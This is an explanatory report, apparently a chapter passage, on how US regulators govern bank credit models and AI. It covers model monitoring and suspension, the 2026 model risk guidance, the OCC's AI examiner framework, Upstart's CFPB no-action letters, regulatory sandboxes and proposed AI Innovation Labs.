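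If validators find that the model underestimates risk for self-employed people, the bank's model committee could approve it for employees only and send other applicants to a loan officer. If the bank has an urgent reason to launch before validation is finished, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. For example, the committee might allow up to 500 loans a month until the tests are done.

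#### Monitoring and suspension

After the launch, staff check whether the applicants still resemble those the developers had in mind. Banks often use the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants in risk band i when the developers built the model, and aᵢ is the share now.

| Estimated risk | At development | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
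| Below 6% | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| 6% to 12% | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| 12% to 18% | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Above 18% | 15% | 25% | 0.051 |

The total is 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.10 calls for a closer look and one above 0.25 means the population has changed substantially. A recession, a new advertising campaign or a broken data feed could each have produced these figures, and the index does not show which, so someone has to find out.

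The more important check compares estimates with outcomes. The model estimated that 8% of the first 5,000 loans, or 400, would default within a year, but 520 did, which is 1.3 times the estimate. If the estimates were right and defaults were independent, chance would typically move the number of defaults by about 19, so the model is wrong or the economy has changed. The bank's written plan requires an investigation at a ratio of 1.15 and suspension at 1.25. The head of personal lending therefore has to stop using the model for new loans, even if the quarter's sales targets depend on it.

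A bank that waited a year for this result would have made thousands more bad loans, so it also needs faster warnings, such as the share of borrowers who miss their first payment. Some events should stop a model even without statistical evidence. The bank might suspend it if the platform changed the version without notice, if a credit bureau's data arrived with empty columns, or if staff found that refusal letters gave the wrong reasons.

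If the bank suspends the model, the old scorecard is a more realistic substitute than loan officers, who could not take over at short notice if each handled only about 100 files a month. The bank could instead keep using the model and apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to its output. If the model still ranks applicants well but its estimates are too low, multiplying each one by 1.3 would correct the average. If it kept the cut-off at 12%, the bank would then refuse everyone whose original estimate was above 9.2%. The few people who chose the overlay would have refused more applicants than a loan officer does in a career, and a later review of one file could not undo their decision.

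### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their earlier guidance, known to bankers as SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The OCC announced the new text in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the OCC's handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The 1997 bulletin had an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance in credit scoring. The agencies' guidance on model risk now covers credit models as one kind of model among many.

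| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All those under the OCC and Federal Reserve; from 2017, FDIC-supervised banks above $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks above $30 billion |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Inventory | Something banks should maintain | "Common industry practice" |
| Board of directors | Responsible, with senior management, for the overall framework | No mention |
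| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including harm to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

The agencies still describe effective challenge, testing before use, comparison with real outcomes and continued monitoring as sound practice, and apply the same principles to models from vendors. The bank in the example could follow the cycle above under either version, but it now has much more freedom to do less.

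Some of that freedom is reasonable. A bank may have hundreds of models, and an annual review of one that forecasts cash withdrawals at a few branches would take time away from reviewing the credit model. Small banks had also read the old guidance as stricter than the OCC intended, and in 2025 the OCC told them that it did not require a full validation every year.

The $30 billion figure is harder to defend for platform lending. The partner bank has only $2 billion in assets but relies on a complex model that another company built and runs. The agencies recognise that the guidance may be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are complex and widespread, or if its activities go beyond traditional community banking. This bank seems to meet both conditions. But its managers will make that judgement before any examiner does, and they save money if they decide the guidance is not relevant.

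The definition of a model has also narrowed to "complex" quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Earnest's knockout rule against non-citizens without green cards would therefore not count as a model. A bank could carefully validate its boosted trees but never test a one-line rule that turns away more people. Anti-discrimination law would still apply to the rule, but model risk staff would have less reason to look at it.

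#### Where a boosted credit model falls

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the 2026 guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. According to a footnote in the Federal Reserve text, the principles do apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. A gradient-boosted credit model calculates a number from an applicant's data, so the guidance covers it, as it does a logistic regression.

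A single loan decision can involve both a model that the guidance covers and an AI agent that it does not. Suppose the agent reads an applicant's payslips and enters an income of $3,100 a month, which the boosted model then uses to estimate the risk. Validators of the model should still test the quality of its inputs, and they could catch the agent's errors that way. But the guidance does not address anything else the agent might do, such as emailing the applicant for more documents or closing the application when no reply comes.

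Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to the exclusion in an August response to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. It argued that the 2011 guidance had treated novelty and complexity as reasons for more care, and that banks now had to govern their riskiest systems without guidance. It recommended applying the same principles to generative and agentic AI, adapted to the technology. The criticism is fair, but the unexplained refusals that worry the group most come largely from machine-learning credit models, which the guidance covers.

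The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the looser text's flexibility as an honest response to technology that depends heavily on how people use it. The agencies also told banks to base controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover on their existing risk management, and promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

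#### What an examiner can do about a badly managed model

Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance. This is a modest change, because guidance has never had the force of law and the agencies had already adopted rules to that effect in 2021. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

Examiners also now have less room to object early. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that on 27 August 2026 the two agencies finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far they can look back. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* adds that the agencies want examiners to focus less on process and documentation. Model validation and model inventories fall into those categories. The New York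 Attorney General and 15 other attorneys general, including Colorado's, had opposed a proposal by the two agencies to narrow supervision and warned of harm to millions of people.

The effect of supervision on applicants depends on the kind of mistake a model makes. If the $2 billion bank makes 20,000 loans a year and its model misses a rise in the default rate from 8% to 11%, 600 more borrowers default. Each default turns an expected gain of $900 into a loss of $6,600, so the mistake costs the bank $4.5 million. If the model instead wrongly refuses 1,000 people whose true default risk is 10%, those people go without a loan, but the bank gives up only about $150 on each, or $150,000 in total, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of its assets. An examiner looking for material financial risks would have good reason to pursue the missed defaults and almost none to pursue the wrongful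 refusals.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap left by the exclusion with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. The title follows a presidential order that renamed the technology. The term covers everything that federal law already classed as artificial intelligence and does not imply a system more capable than people.

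The OCC's framework (2026) includes credit decisions among the uses that examiners may look at. But the OCC notes that the April guidance already applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI. The April guidance is therefore the main document for the Colorado refusal, while the framework would matter more for the agent that reads the payslips.

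The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. The examples in the table apply each pillar to that agent.

| Pillar | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | The agent may record an income but may not contact an employer |
| Risk | What happens if it fails | A wrong income leads to a refusal or an unaffordable loan |
| Control | How the bank prevents harmful actions | An employee confirms figures that would change a decision |
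| Oversight | Who monitors it and who answers for it | The head of verification gets a weekly count of errors |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Staff can switch the agent off and read payslips themselves |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls work | Auditors submit payslips with known errors and see what happens |

#### How much human involvement

The OCC's framework covers both a human in the loop and a human on the loop, and the agency has no general preference between them. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may adjust human involvement to the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and the volume of its work.

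In applying this to the payslip agent, the bank might judge the consequences fairly serious, because income can decide whether an applicant gets the loan. The agent's autonomy depends on whether it is designed to suggest a figure to an employee or enter it straight into the credit model. A refusal is partly reversible, because the bank can reopen the case if the applicant complains in time. A loan that the borrower cannot afford is much harder to undo once the money has gone out.

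High volume makes checking more important but also harder to do in full. If the agent handles 20,000 applications a month and misreads one payslip in 200, it makes 100 errors a month. But checking every figure, at five minutes each, would take nearly 1,670 hours, the work of about ten full-time employees, and almost all of the checks would find nothing wrong. The bank could instead run the credit model twice, once with the income the applicant stated and once with the income the agent recorded. If the two results fall on opposite sides of the cut-off in 800 cases, a person could check those in 67 hours (a human in the loop) and sample some of the rest (a human on the loop).

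The OCC also advises examiners to consider when a system would have to stop. Morrison Foerster's summary lists documenting the circumstances that may call for human review or suspension and, for more consequential systems, testing the arrangements for suspension and recovery. Testing is worthwhile because a bank that has never switched off its agent may discover during a real failure that the employees who used to read payslips have left.

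#### Guidance that binds nobody

The OCC's framework for examiners creates no duties for banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not even expect banks to assess themselves against it. They probably will anyway. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026), a Reuters report, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, and compliance officers have good reason to want to know the questions before an examiner arrives. But a bank that had no answers would not have broken any rule, and the examiner might have little to record.

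### The dispute over the framework

Better Markets criticised the framework on 23 November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group argues that the OCC did not address the risk that a model will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and left banks to work out for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal can call its processes credible.

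The OCC can reply that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give reasons. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC acknowledges in its framework that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but may make an outcome harder to explain. The reply is legally correct but weak as supervision, because an examiner's guide is useful when it gives examiners a way to check that a bank is meeting its legal duty. An examiner could easily ask a bank to reproduce the reasons for 50 refusals chosen at random. Better Markets' complaint applies even more to the April guidance, which governs boosted credit models but mentions neither fair lending nor the reasons for a refusal. A stronger framework for generative AI would do little to help the Colorado applicant.

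Phillip Basil, who directs the group's work on financial stability, said that the OCC had left out the basic principle that directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. Under the framework, the board and senior management "may" set an appetite for AI risk and identify accountable executives. Because these steps are optional and the April guidance does not mention directors at all, Basil has identified a real change from 2011.

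Basil also found the OCC inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one and says banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it, but suggests elsewhere that a board might define one. These statements are compatible, because a bank may set a separate risk appetite without being required to. An examiner who finds that a bank has no limits specific to AI will still struggle to know whether to object.

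The argument for the OCC's approach is that it classifies systems by what they could do wrong. The OCC compares a simple rules-based agent that can start payments with a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Rules based on technical complexity would put the stricter controls on the drafting tool. The OCC's refusal to make AI a separate category also helps. If one department watched credit losses from scorecards and another watched losses from boosted trees, it could take longer to notice that both were rising for the same reason.

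The OCC also plans to update the framework regularly, which is easier with guidance than with a formal rule. Detailed requirements for today's agents might be out of date within a year. This is a convincing reason to use guidance for controls, but not for deciding who is responsible. However the technology develops, a bank can name a person accountable for a system and keep enough records to reconstruct a decision. Better Markets had asked for both in August, along with independent audits. LeFlore gave the OCC some credit for addressing AI and called on the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to take AI's risks seriously as well.

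Banks may find it hard to name the person responsible. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, asks whether a bank could tell its regulator, without first making a phone call, which individual answers for each AI agent in its critical processes. Credit models have inventory entries and owners because banks have had years to build the habit, but an agent that an employee set up in an afternoon may have neither.

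### Accountability without a person in every loop

British and international officials have questioned whether a human in the loop is much of a safeguard. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, thought keeping overall accountability was more important.

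Their position fits much of the evidence on lending, in which reviewers who had only the same information as the model often added little. It also fits the volume of automated decisions, since a few people would have to approve thousands a day. Requiring a clerk to approve each decision can put responsibility on the wrong person. If a clerk with 72 seconds per case approves 400 refusals and the model later proves faulty, the bank can blame the clerk, who had no means of discovering the fault. The manager who chose the model and set the clerk's quota is a better person to hold responsible.

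The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires financial firms to assign responsibilities to named senior managers. If a firm breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, regulators can take action against that manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. At the applicant's bank in Leeds, the executive in charge of consumer lending could not avoid responsibility by saying that an algorithm made the decisions. The cycle of validation, monitoring and suspension would give the executive evidence of reasonable steps. US federal banking law has no general equivalent, although regulators can penalise individual bankers for misconduct.

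Accountability mostly works after the harm is done, so fining an executive in 2028 does not help someone refused credit in 2026. It also works only if someone detects the failure, and banks are least likely to detect wrongful refusals. The officials' argument is therefore a good reason not to have a clerk review every decision, but not a good reason to remove an applicant's right to ask for a review, which UK law keeps alongside executive accountability.

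### Lenders that no prudential supervisor reaches

Prudential supervisors check that financial firms are sound, mainly to protect depositors and the wider financial system. In the United States, the three federal bank agencies do this for banks, and the National Credit Union Administration does it for federally insured credit unions. Lenders that take no deposits generally have no federal prudential supervisor. These include state-licensed online lenders, independent car finance companies, payday lenders and many providers of instalment plans at shop checkouts.

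If the Colorado platform were itself the lender for the $10,000 loan, under a state licence, it could use the same model, data and cut-off. It would still have to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and give reasons for the refusal. But neither the April guidance nor the OCC's framework would apply to it, and no federal bank examiner would ask to see its validation report. The gap exists because prudential supervision is concerned with insured deposits, and none are at risk if the platform fails, even though the refused applicant is in the same position either way.

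Other authorities cover part of the gap. State banking departments license non-bank lenders and can examine them, usually for compliance with licensing and consumer law. The CFPB can examine certain non-bank lenders, including those that offer mortgages, payday loans and private student loans, but Better Markets describes a sustained campaign to cut the agency's funding and staff and halt its supervision. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state regulators' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the playbook could reach many partner banks too small for the federal guidance. However, it is designed for examining banks, and a state would have to choose to apply something similar to its licensed lenders.

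Some non-bank lenders have adopted bank standards voluntarily. RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's blog on risk management, says that financial technology companies based their own policies on the 2011 guidance because it was the most concrete text available. A vendor has reason to stress how many firms need such policies, but the claim is plausible because banks and investors want evidence of control before they buy a platform's loans. If the claim is right, the less specific 2026 text may weaken practice at companies it never covered.

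Earnest is not a bank, but its 2025 settlement with Massachusetts required it to adopt parts of model risk management, including the inventory and the annual tests. The company had stopped using the Cohort Default Rate almost eight years earlier.

Federal supervisors can oversee a lending platform's model indirectly by asking each of its partner banks how it controls its vendor. They also have legal authority to examine certain services that other companies perform for banks. If the OCC approves Upstart's application for a national bank charter, federal supervisors would directly supervise lending by Upstart's own bank.

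Supervisors who examine banks one at a time can still miss the importance of a shared model. Suppose 100 banks each hold $20 million of loans from one platform. Under the April guidance, a bank may treat a model as immaterial if its exposure is small and the model's purpose is not critical. The bank then has to do little more than keep the model on a list and watch for changes. Each of the 100 banks could reasonably judge the platform's model immaterial, yet together they would hold $2 billion of loans approved using it. Better Markets reports that the Federal Reserve has raised a related concern with Congress about a "monoculture of models," in which financial institutions all rely on the same outside providers.

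## No-action letters and regulatory sandboxes

Federal bank supervisors learn about a lending platform's model mostly through the platform's partner banks. A regulator can also get information about the model directly from the platform by offering it some protection from enforcement in return. Upstart had such an arrangement with the CFPB from 2017 to 2022, and senators have since proposed a much broader scheme for companies that use AI in finance.

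### Five kinds of arrangement

People often call any such arrangement a sandbox, but the protection can range from almost nothing to the suspension of a rule. Suppose the Colorado platform wants to add cash-flow data from bank accounts to its model and worries that the change might break anti-discrimination law.

In a no-action letter, a regulator says that it does not intend to act against the platform for using the model the platform has described. The letter does not change the law or anyone else's right to enforce it. A safe harbour, by contrast, is a legal provision that removes liability for conduct that meets certain conditions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) contains one for anyone who acts in good faith in line with an official interpretation or approval from the CFPB. A platform with such an approval could raise it as a defence in court.

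A waiver suspends or changes a rule for a particular firm. An agency might give the platform 60 days instead of 30 to send refusal notices. In a supervised test, the platform would try the new model on perhaps 2,000 real applicants and report the results to officials, with every rule still in force. A regulatory sandbox is a programme that can use any of these tools, so an applicant can learn very little from the name alone about which protections remain.

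| | Whom it binds | What it covers | What the firm usually owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | The agency that wrote it, until it withdraws the letter | One firm's product, as described | Reports and notice of changes |
| Safe harbour | Courts hearing claims under that statute | Conduct that meets the conditions | Good faith and compliance with the conditions |
| Waiver | The agency that grants it, and others if the law says so | A particular rule, often for a fixed time | Another way of serving the rule's purpose |
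| Supervised test | Nobody, beyond existing law | A trial with a limited number of customers | Data and access for officials |
| Sandbox | Depends on the tools it uses | Products admitted to the programme | The programme's terms |

### The first Upstart letter

The CFPB issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart, on 14 September 2017. In it, the agency's staff stated that they had "no present intent" to recommend supervisory or enforcement action against the company under ECOA. The assurance came from the staff and covered only their present intentions, so the agency's leaders could have decided otherwise later.

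The letter covered the underwriting and pricing model described in Upstart's application. In its announcement, *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation*, the CFPB said it was not endorsing any particular variable or modelling technique. Mondaq, a legal news site, reported that the letter applied only to unsecured, non-revolving credit, which excludes credit cards. It also reported that the CFPB denied the letter was a waiver, a safe harbour or an interpretation of the law. Other lenders with similar models could not rely on the letter. The law firm Manatt contrasted this with traditional no-action letters from Securities and Exchange Commission staff, and noted that Upstart's letter would expire after three years.

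In return, Upstart had to give the CFPB information about its loan applications, how it decided which to approve, how it would reduce risks to consumers and how far the model widened access to credit. It reported every quarter.

Upstart said in its 2020 application for a new letter that it wanted this protection because lenders could not tell whether their AI models passed the statistical tests regulators expected them to run. The general ban on discrimination was clear, but regulators had not said what test results would suggest an unjustified disparate impact.

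### The results the CFPB published

Ficklin and Watkins (2019), in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, published results from the first letter on the CFPB's website. According to the main figures on Upstart's own site, its model approved 27% more borrowers than a traditional model, at an average APR 16% lower. Reg Report's *Bureau asserts use of 'alternative data' by one firm reaped benefits* (2019) adds that the model approved applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often. It also reports that applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to be approved, and those with incomes below $50,000 were 13% more likely.

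Upstart had computed these results, and the CFPB's publication of them made the comparison look more official than it was. The "traditional model" was hypothetical, as in the company's later simulations. Upstart built it from its own approximation of the variables in a credit score, plus the loan amount, monthly income, debt relative to income, and the numbers of credit inquiries and accounts. A real bank might have used different variables or a more generous cut-off.

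The percentages are relative changes. If the traditional model approved 30 of every 100 applicants, a model that approved 27% more would approve about 38. Upstart reported that its APRs in 2018 were 3.57 percentage points lower. If that figure and the 16% reduction describe the same loans, the average APR fell from about 22.3% to 18.7%, a large saving that still left the loans expensive.

For 2019, Upstart reported 44% more approvals than the traditional model and APRs 4.79 percentage points lower. The approval lead had been 27% in 2018, and Upstart described the change as a 13% improvement in approvals, since 1.44 / 1.27 is about 1.13. That calculation assumes that the traditional model would have approved the same share of applicants in both years. If weaker applicants had reduced that share from 30% to 26%, Upstart's own approval rate would have fallen from 38.1% to 37.4%, even as its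 lead over the traditional model grew.

The CFPB also reported that the fair-lending tests showed no disparities requiring further analysis under the compliance plan. Those tests compared Upstart's model with the traditional one for minority, female and older applicants. From these results alone, an official would not have learned about gaps in approval rates between groups, such as the one that Relman Colfax, the outside monitor, later found for Black applicants.

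### Renewal, new variables and termination

The CFPB extended the first letter to 1 December 2020 while it considered the new application, and issued a second letter on 30 November. Upstart agreed to more fair-lending tests and more extensive reporting under what it called a Model Risk Assessment Plan. It also had to tell the CFPB about significant changes to the model before making them.

On 13 April 2022, Upstart gave notice that it intended to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The CFPB said it needed enough time to review the effects of the changes rigorously. Upstart asked the CFPB to terminate the no-action letter so that it could change the model without that review, and the CFPB did so on 8 June.

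ECOA still applied to Upstart afterwards, and the CFPB could still investigate the company. But Upstart no longer had to report changes in advance, so the agency stopped getting regular information about the model just as the model was about to change substantially.

The termination shows that a regulator has little power over a firm in a voluntary scheme. The CFPB could insist on reviewing the new variables only as long as Upstart valued the letter more than speed. The letter was probably most useful when Upstart was a small company that needed to reassure banks. By 2021 its partners were making 1.3 million loans a year, totalling $11.8 billion.

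### Prior review of a model that keeps changing

Regulators need to know which model they are protecting from enforcement. If Upstart could have changed any variable without telling anyone, the CFPB would in effect have promised not to act against a model it had never seen. But much of the benefit of machine learning comes from updates. In 2017, Upstart said its model constantly improved in response to daily repayment data. The company released many minor versions and nine major ones between 2014 and 2020, or about one major version every eight months, so a three-year letter would have covered four or five major versions.

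By Upstart's own measure, the model's accuracy advantage over a traditional benchmark grew by an average of 1.34% a month. If officials had delayed every improvement by six months, the advantage would have been about 8% smaller. During the delay, the older model would have refused some applicants whom the improved one would have approved.

Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how often updates go wrong. Suppose a new version of the Colorado platform's model would correctly approve 500 more people a month, and a review takes four months. The review costs 2,000 people a loan, or at least makes them wait. Suppose also that a faulty version would wrongly refuse 3,000 people a month for six months before anyone noticed, a total of 18,000, and that reviewers catch half of all faults. The review then prevents more wrongful refusals than it causes if the chance of a fault is above 22%:

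2,000 / (0.5 × 18,000) ≈ 0.22.

Few routine updates are likely to be that risky. Retraining a model on another three months of loans, with the same variables, is much less likely to introduce a serious fault than adding dozens of variables from a new supplier. It would make sense for a regulator to agree in advance on tests of accuracy and group differences, let the firm release routine updates that pass, and review only larger changes. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get approval for a plan of future changes.

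This approach would not have prevented the dispute over Upstart's variables in 2022, because officials would still want to review a large batch of new variables. The regulator could make the delay less harmful by letting the firm use the new version for a small share of applicants during the review. Officials would then have real decisions to examine, and a fault would affect perhaps 5% of applicants instead of all of them.

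### The CFPB's policies from 2016 to 2025

The CFPB adopted its first no-action policy in February 2016, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues its First No-Action Letter* (2017). The agency designed the policy to produce only a few letters a year and took 19 months to issue the first. Under new leadership, it decided the policy was too restrictive and replaced it with two new ones in September 2019.

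One was a revised policy on no-action letters. According to a later summary (CFPB, 2025), the agency itself would now tell a firm that it would not make supervisory findings or bring an action on certain matters, which was a firmer commitment than a statement of what staff intended to recommend. The other policy created the Compliance Assistance Sandbox, in which the CFPB could approve a product under the safe harbours in ECOA and two other statutes, one on loan disclosures and one on electronic payments.

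The CFPB changed direction again in 2022 and let both policies lapse on 30 September. It had concluded that they did not advance their stated aim of encouraging innovation that benefits consumers, were not transparent enough and allowed too little public participation. ICBA (2022), a trade association for community banks, had supported the policies and described their end as part of the agency's wider retreat from its innovation programmes.

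The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) gives the agency's reasons more fully. Other companies had models similar to Upstart's, but Upstart became a market leader after receiving its letter, and some outside observers took the letter as a finding that the model complied with ECOA. Upstart's shares began trading about two weeks after the second letter. The CFPB had also approved a product from Payactiv, which advances workers part of their pay, but approved no other company of that kind. It later found evidence that Payactiv was using the approval in marketing to suggest an official endorsement. After the CFPB warned that it might end the approval, Payactiv asked it to do so.

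These examples show a real danger of favouritism, though not that the letters caused either company's success. Upstart might have grown quickly without one.

The CFPB reopened both programmes on 10 January 2025, just over a week before a change of administration, as Banking Dive noted. The new sandbox policy had strict conditions. The agency would:

- approve a product only if it met an unmet consumer need;
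- invite the applicant's competitors to apply and never approve a single firm on a topic;
- publish applications for 60 days of comment;
- ban recipients from advertising an approval;
- generally reject firms represented by former CFPB lawyers, and reject any firm with a recent enforcement record.

An approval would also end automatically if the firm materially changed its product without getting an amendment. Under that condition, Upstart would have lost its protection in 2022 as soon as it used the new variables. The condition protects the public from a firm that runs a different model from the one it described. But it would make an approval almost useless for a model that needs substantial updates every few months, unless the CFPB could decide on amendments quickly.

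The CFPB withdrew both policies in May 2025, four months after issuing them. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists them among the withdrawn documents. The agency appears to have published no replacement. A lender can still write to the CFPB, and the safe harbour in ECOA still exists, but no current policy explains how to apply or what the agency would require in return.

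Lenders also have less reason to apply. The uncertainty that Upstart described in 2020 was largely about disparate impact, which the CFPB removed from Regulation B in 2026. The remaining legal risk comes mainly from the states, and a CFPB letter does little to reduce it.

### Whether a federal letter protects a lender from anyone else

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* reports that a group of state attorneys general called the 2019 policies "ill-considered changes" that undermined state action. Some attorneys general and consumer groups criticised how long the protection lasted, how well the policies protected consumers and how broad the legal safe harbours were.

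A no-action letter cannot stop a state from suing. It records one agency's enforcement plans, and federal law separately allows states to enforce federal consumer financial law. Colorado's attorney general could therefore have sued over Upstart's model while the CFPB's letter was in force. Upstart did not ask the CFPB to coordinate its 2020 application with any other regulator.

An applicant who is refused credit can also sue the lender, because the CFPB's intention not to act is no defence to a private claim. A no-action letter might still discourage a lawsuit or influence a judge, especially if the agency had examined the model closely.

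It is less clear whether a safe harbour protects a lender from suits by states or private plaintiffs. In its 2025 policy, the CFPB wrote that an approval "cannot bind, and never could bind" them, but also that the recipient would be safe from liability under the relevant statute as far as the statute allowed. ECOA's safe harbour is not limited to cases brought by the CFPB, so a lender would have a serious argument that a valid approval also defeated an applicant's ECOA claim, though a court would have to decide. The approval would not protect the lender from a claim under a state's own anti-discrimination law.

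### Sandboxes in the states, Britain and the EU

Arizona opened the first state sandbox for financial products in 2018, under its attorney general. A company can test a product there for up to two years without the state licence it would otherwise need, normally with no more than 10,000 consumers. Utah followed with a financial sandbox in 2019 and one for all industries in 2021. A 2024 law also lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy make agreements with companies that test AI. An agreement can, for example, give a company time to correct a violation or reduce the fines for it, and initially lasts up to a year.

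A state cannot waive federal law, so a lender in either programme must still give applicants reasons for a refusal and must not discriminate. An exemption from a state lending licence may also be of little use to a platform like the one in the Colorado example, because its partner bank makes the loans and already has a charter. A small non-bank lender that wants to try a new product before paying for a licence would gain more.

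The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has run a sandbox since 2016. Through it, the FCA can give a firm limited permission to operate, offer guidance on how the rules apply, or waive some of its own rules. In 2025 the FCA added AI Live Testing, for firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers. FCA staff and outside specialists help the firm decide how to test and monitor the system, but the firm remains responsible for complying with the rules. If a bank tested a new credit model this way, a refused applicant would keep the right to human intervention.

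The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to set up at least one AI sandbox, where a company develops and tests its system under a plan agreed with the authorities. If the company follows the plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith, they may not fine it for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for harm to other people. When it finishes, it gets a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. For tests of high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, the Act generally requires the informed consent of the people involved, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A loan applicant who agreed to such a test could therefore insist that a refusal not be final.

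The EU programme divides the risks more clearly than the CFPB's letters do. A firm that cooperates gets protection from fines, but anyone it harms can still seek compensation. The FCA's live testing gives firms even less protection, so its appeal depends on whether the regulator's advice is useful.

### The proposal for AI Innovation Labs

Senator Mike Rounds introduced the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in July 2025, and Representative French Hill introduced a companion bill in the House. A year later, Senate Republicans added very similar provisions to the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) reported.

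Under section 10509 of the U.S. Senate's *Clarity Act*, six federal agencies, including the CFPB and the three bank agencies, would each run an AI Innovation Lab. A regulated firm could ask to waive or modify a regulation for a product that makes substantial use of AI. It would have to propose an "alternative compliance strategy", explain why this was essential to its operation, and suggest an end date and size limits for the test. The Colorado platform might ask to replace the written refusal notice with a web page where applicants could ask a chatbot questions. If the agency agreed, it could enforce the notice rule only as set out in that strategy, and other federal financial regulators generally could not enforce the rule at all.

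The agency would have to approve an application if the firm showed that it was more likely than not to meet the standards. Among other things, the firm would have to serve the public interest, widen access or protect consumers, and it would also have to improve efficiency, competition or risk management. The sponsors' summary, the U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), describes these two requirements more loosely, as alternatives.

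#### Approval by default

An agency would have 120 days to decide and could extend that by another 120. If it missed the final deadline, the application would count as approved. This would protect firms from officials who never reply, which was a reasonable worry after the CFPB's slow start in 2016. But it would also let a firm operate under weaker rules because an agency had too few staff to decide in time.

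Suppose an agency has six reviewers and each application takes one reviewer 40 working days. Each reviewer can finish about four applications in 240 calendar days, so the agency can finish about 24. If 60 firms apply when the lab opens, the other 36 will be approved without a decision unless the agency rejects them after a hurried review. The CFPB could not finish reviewing one company's new variables in eight weeks. A safer default would be to let the test begin with a few hundred customers while the review continued.

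A bank might not benefit from the deadline as easily. If a national bank wanted a waiver from Regulation B, the OCC and the CFPB would have to approve it jointly, because the CFPB issues that regulation. The bill does not make clear whether the waiver would be approved if one of them did not respond by the deadline.

#### What the bill would leave in force

Americans for Financial Reform (2026) and 77 other groups wrote to Senate leaders in July to oppose the labs. They warned that credit models can amplify discrimination, that almost any company using AI could ask for full waivers of civil-rights and consumer laws, and that people harmed would have "little to no path for redress". They argued that lenders already use AI within existing law and need no exemption. Supporters say the labs would give businesses room to develop new technology while regulators evaluate the risks (JURIST, *Coalition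 pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act*, 2026).

The groups' description of the waivers is probably too broad. Firms could ask to waive regulations but not statutes, so ECOA's ban on discrimination and its requirement to give reasons would remain. The bill also contains no provision taking away the right of states or private plaintiffs to sue. But firms could ask to waive Regulation B, which contains many of the useful details, including the rule that a lender may not simply tell applicants that their score was too low. An applicant who sued over conduct that a federal agency had approved would also have a harder case.

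The exceptions are also narrow. Agencies could still act against fraud, market manipulation, and unsafe or unsound practices, but the list does not include discrimination. An agency could ask a court to stop a test that posed an immediate danger to consumers, but a model that rejected too many creditworthy applicants might not meet that standard.

The bill does not require a firm to tell customers they are part of a test, compensate them for mistakes or check for differences between groups, although an agency could add such conditions. Agencies would send Congress annual reports that combine findings and omit company names, so the public would learn less about an individual lender's model than it learned about Upstart's.

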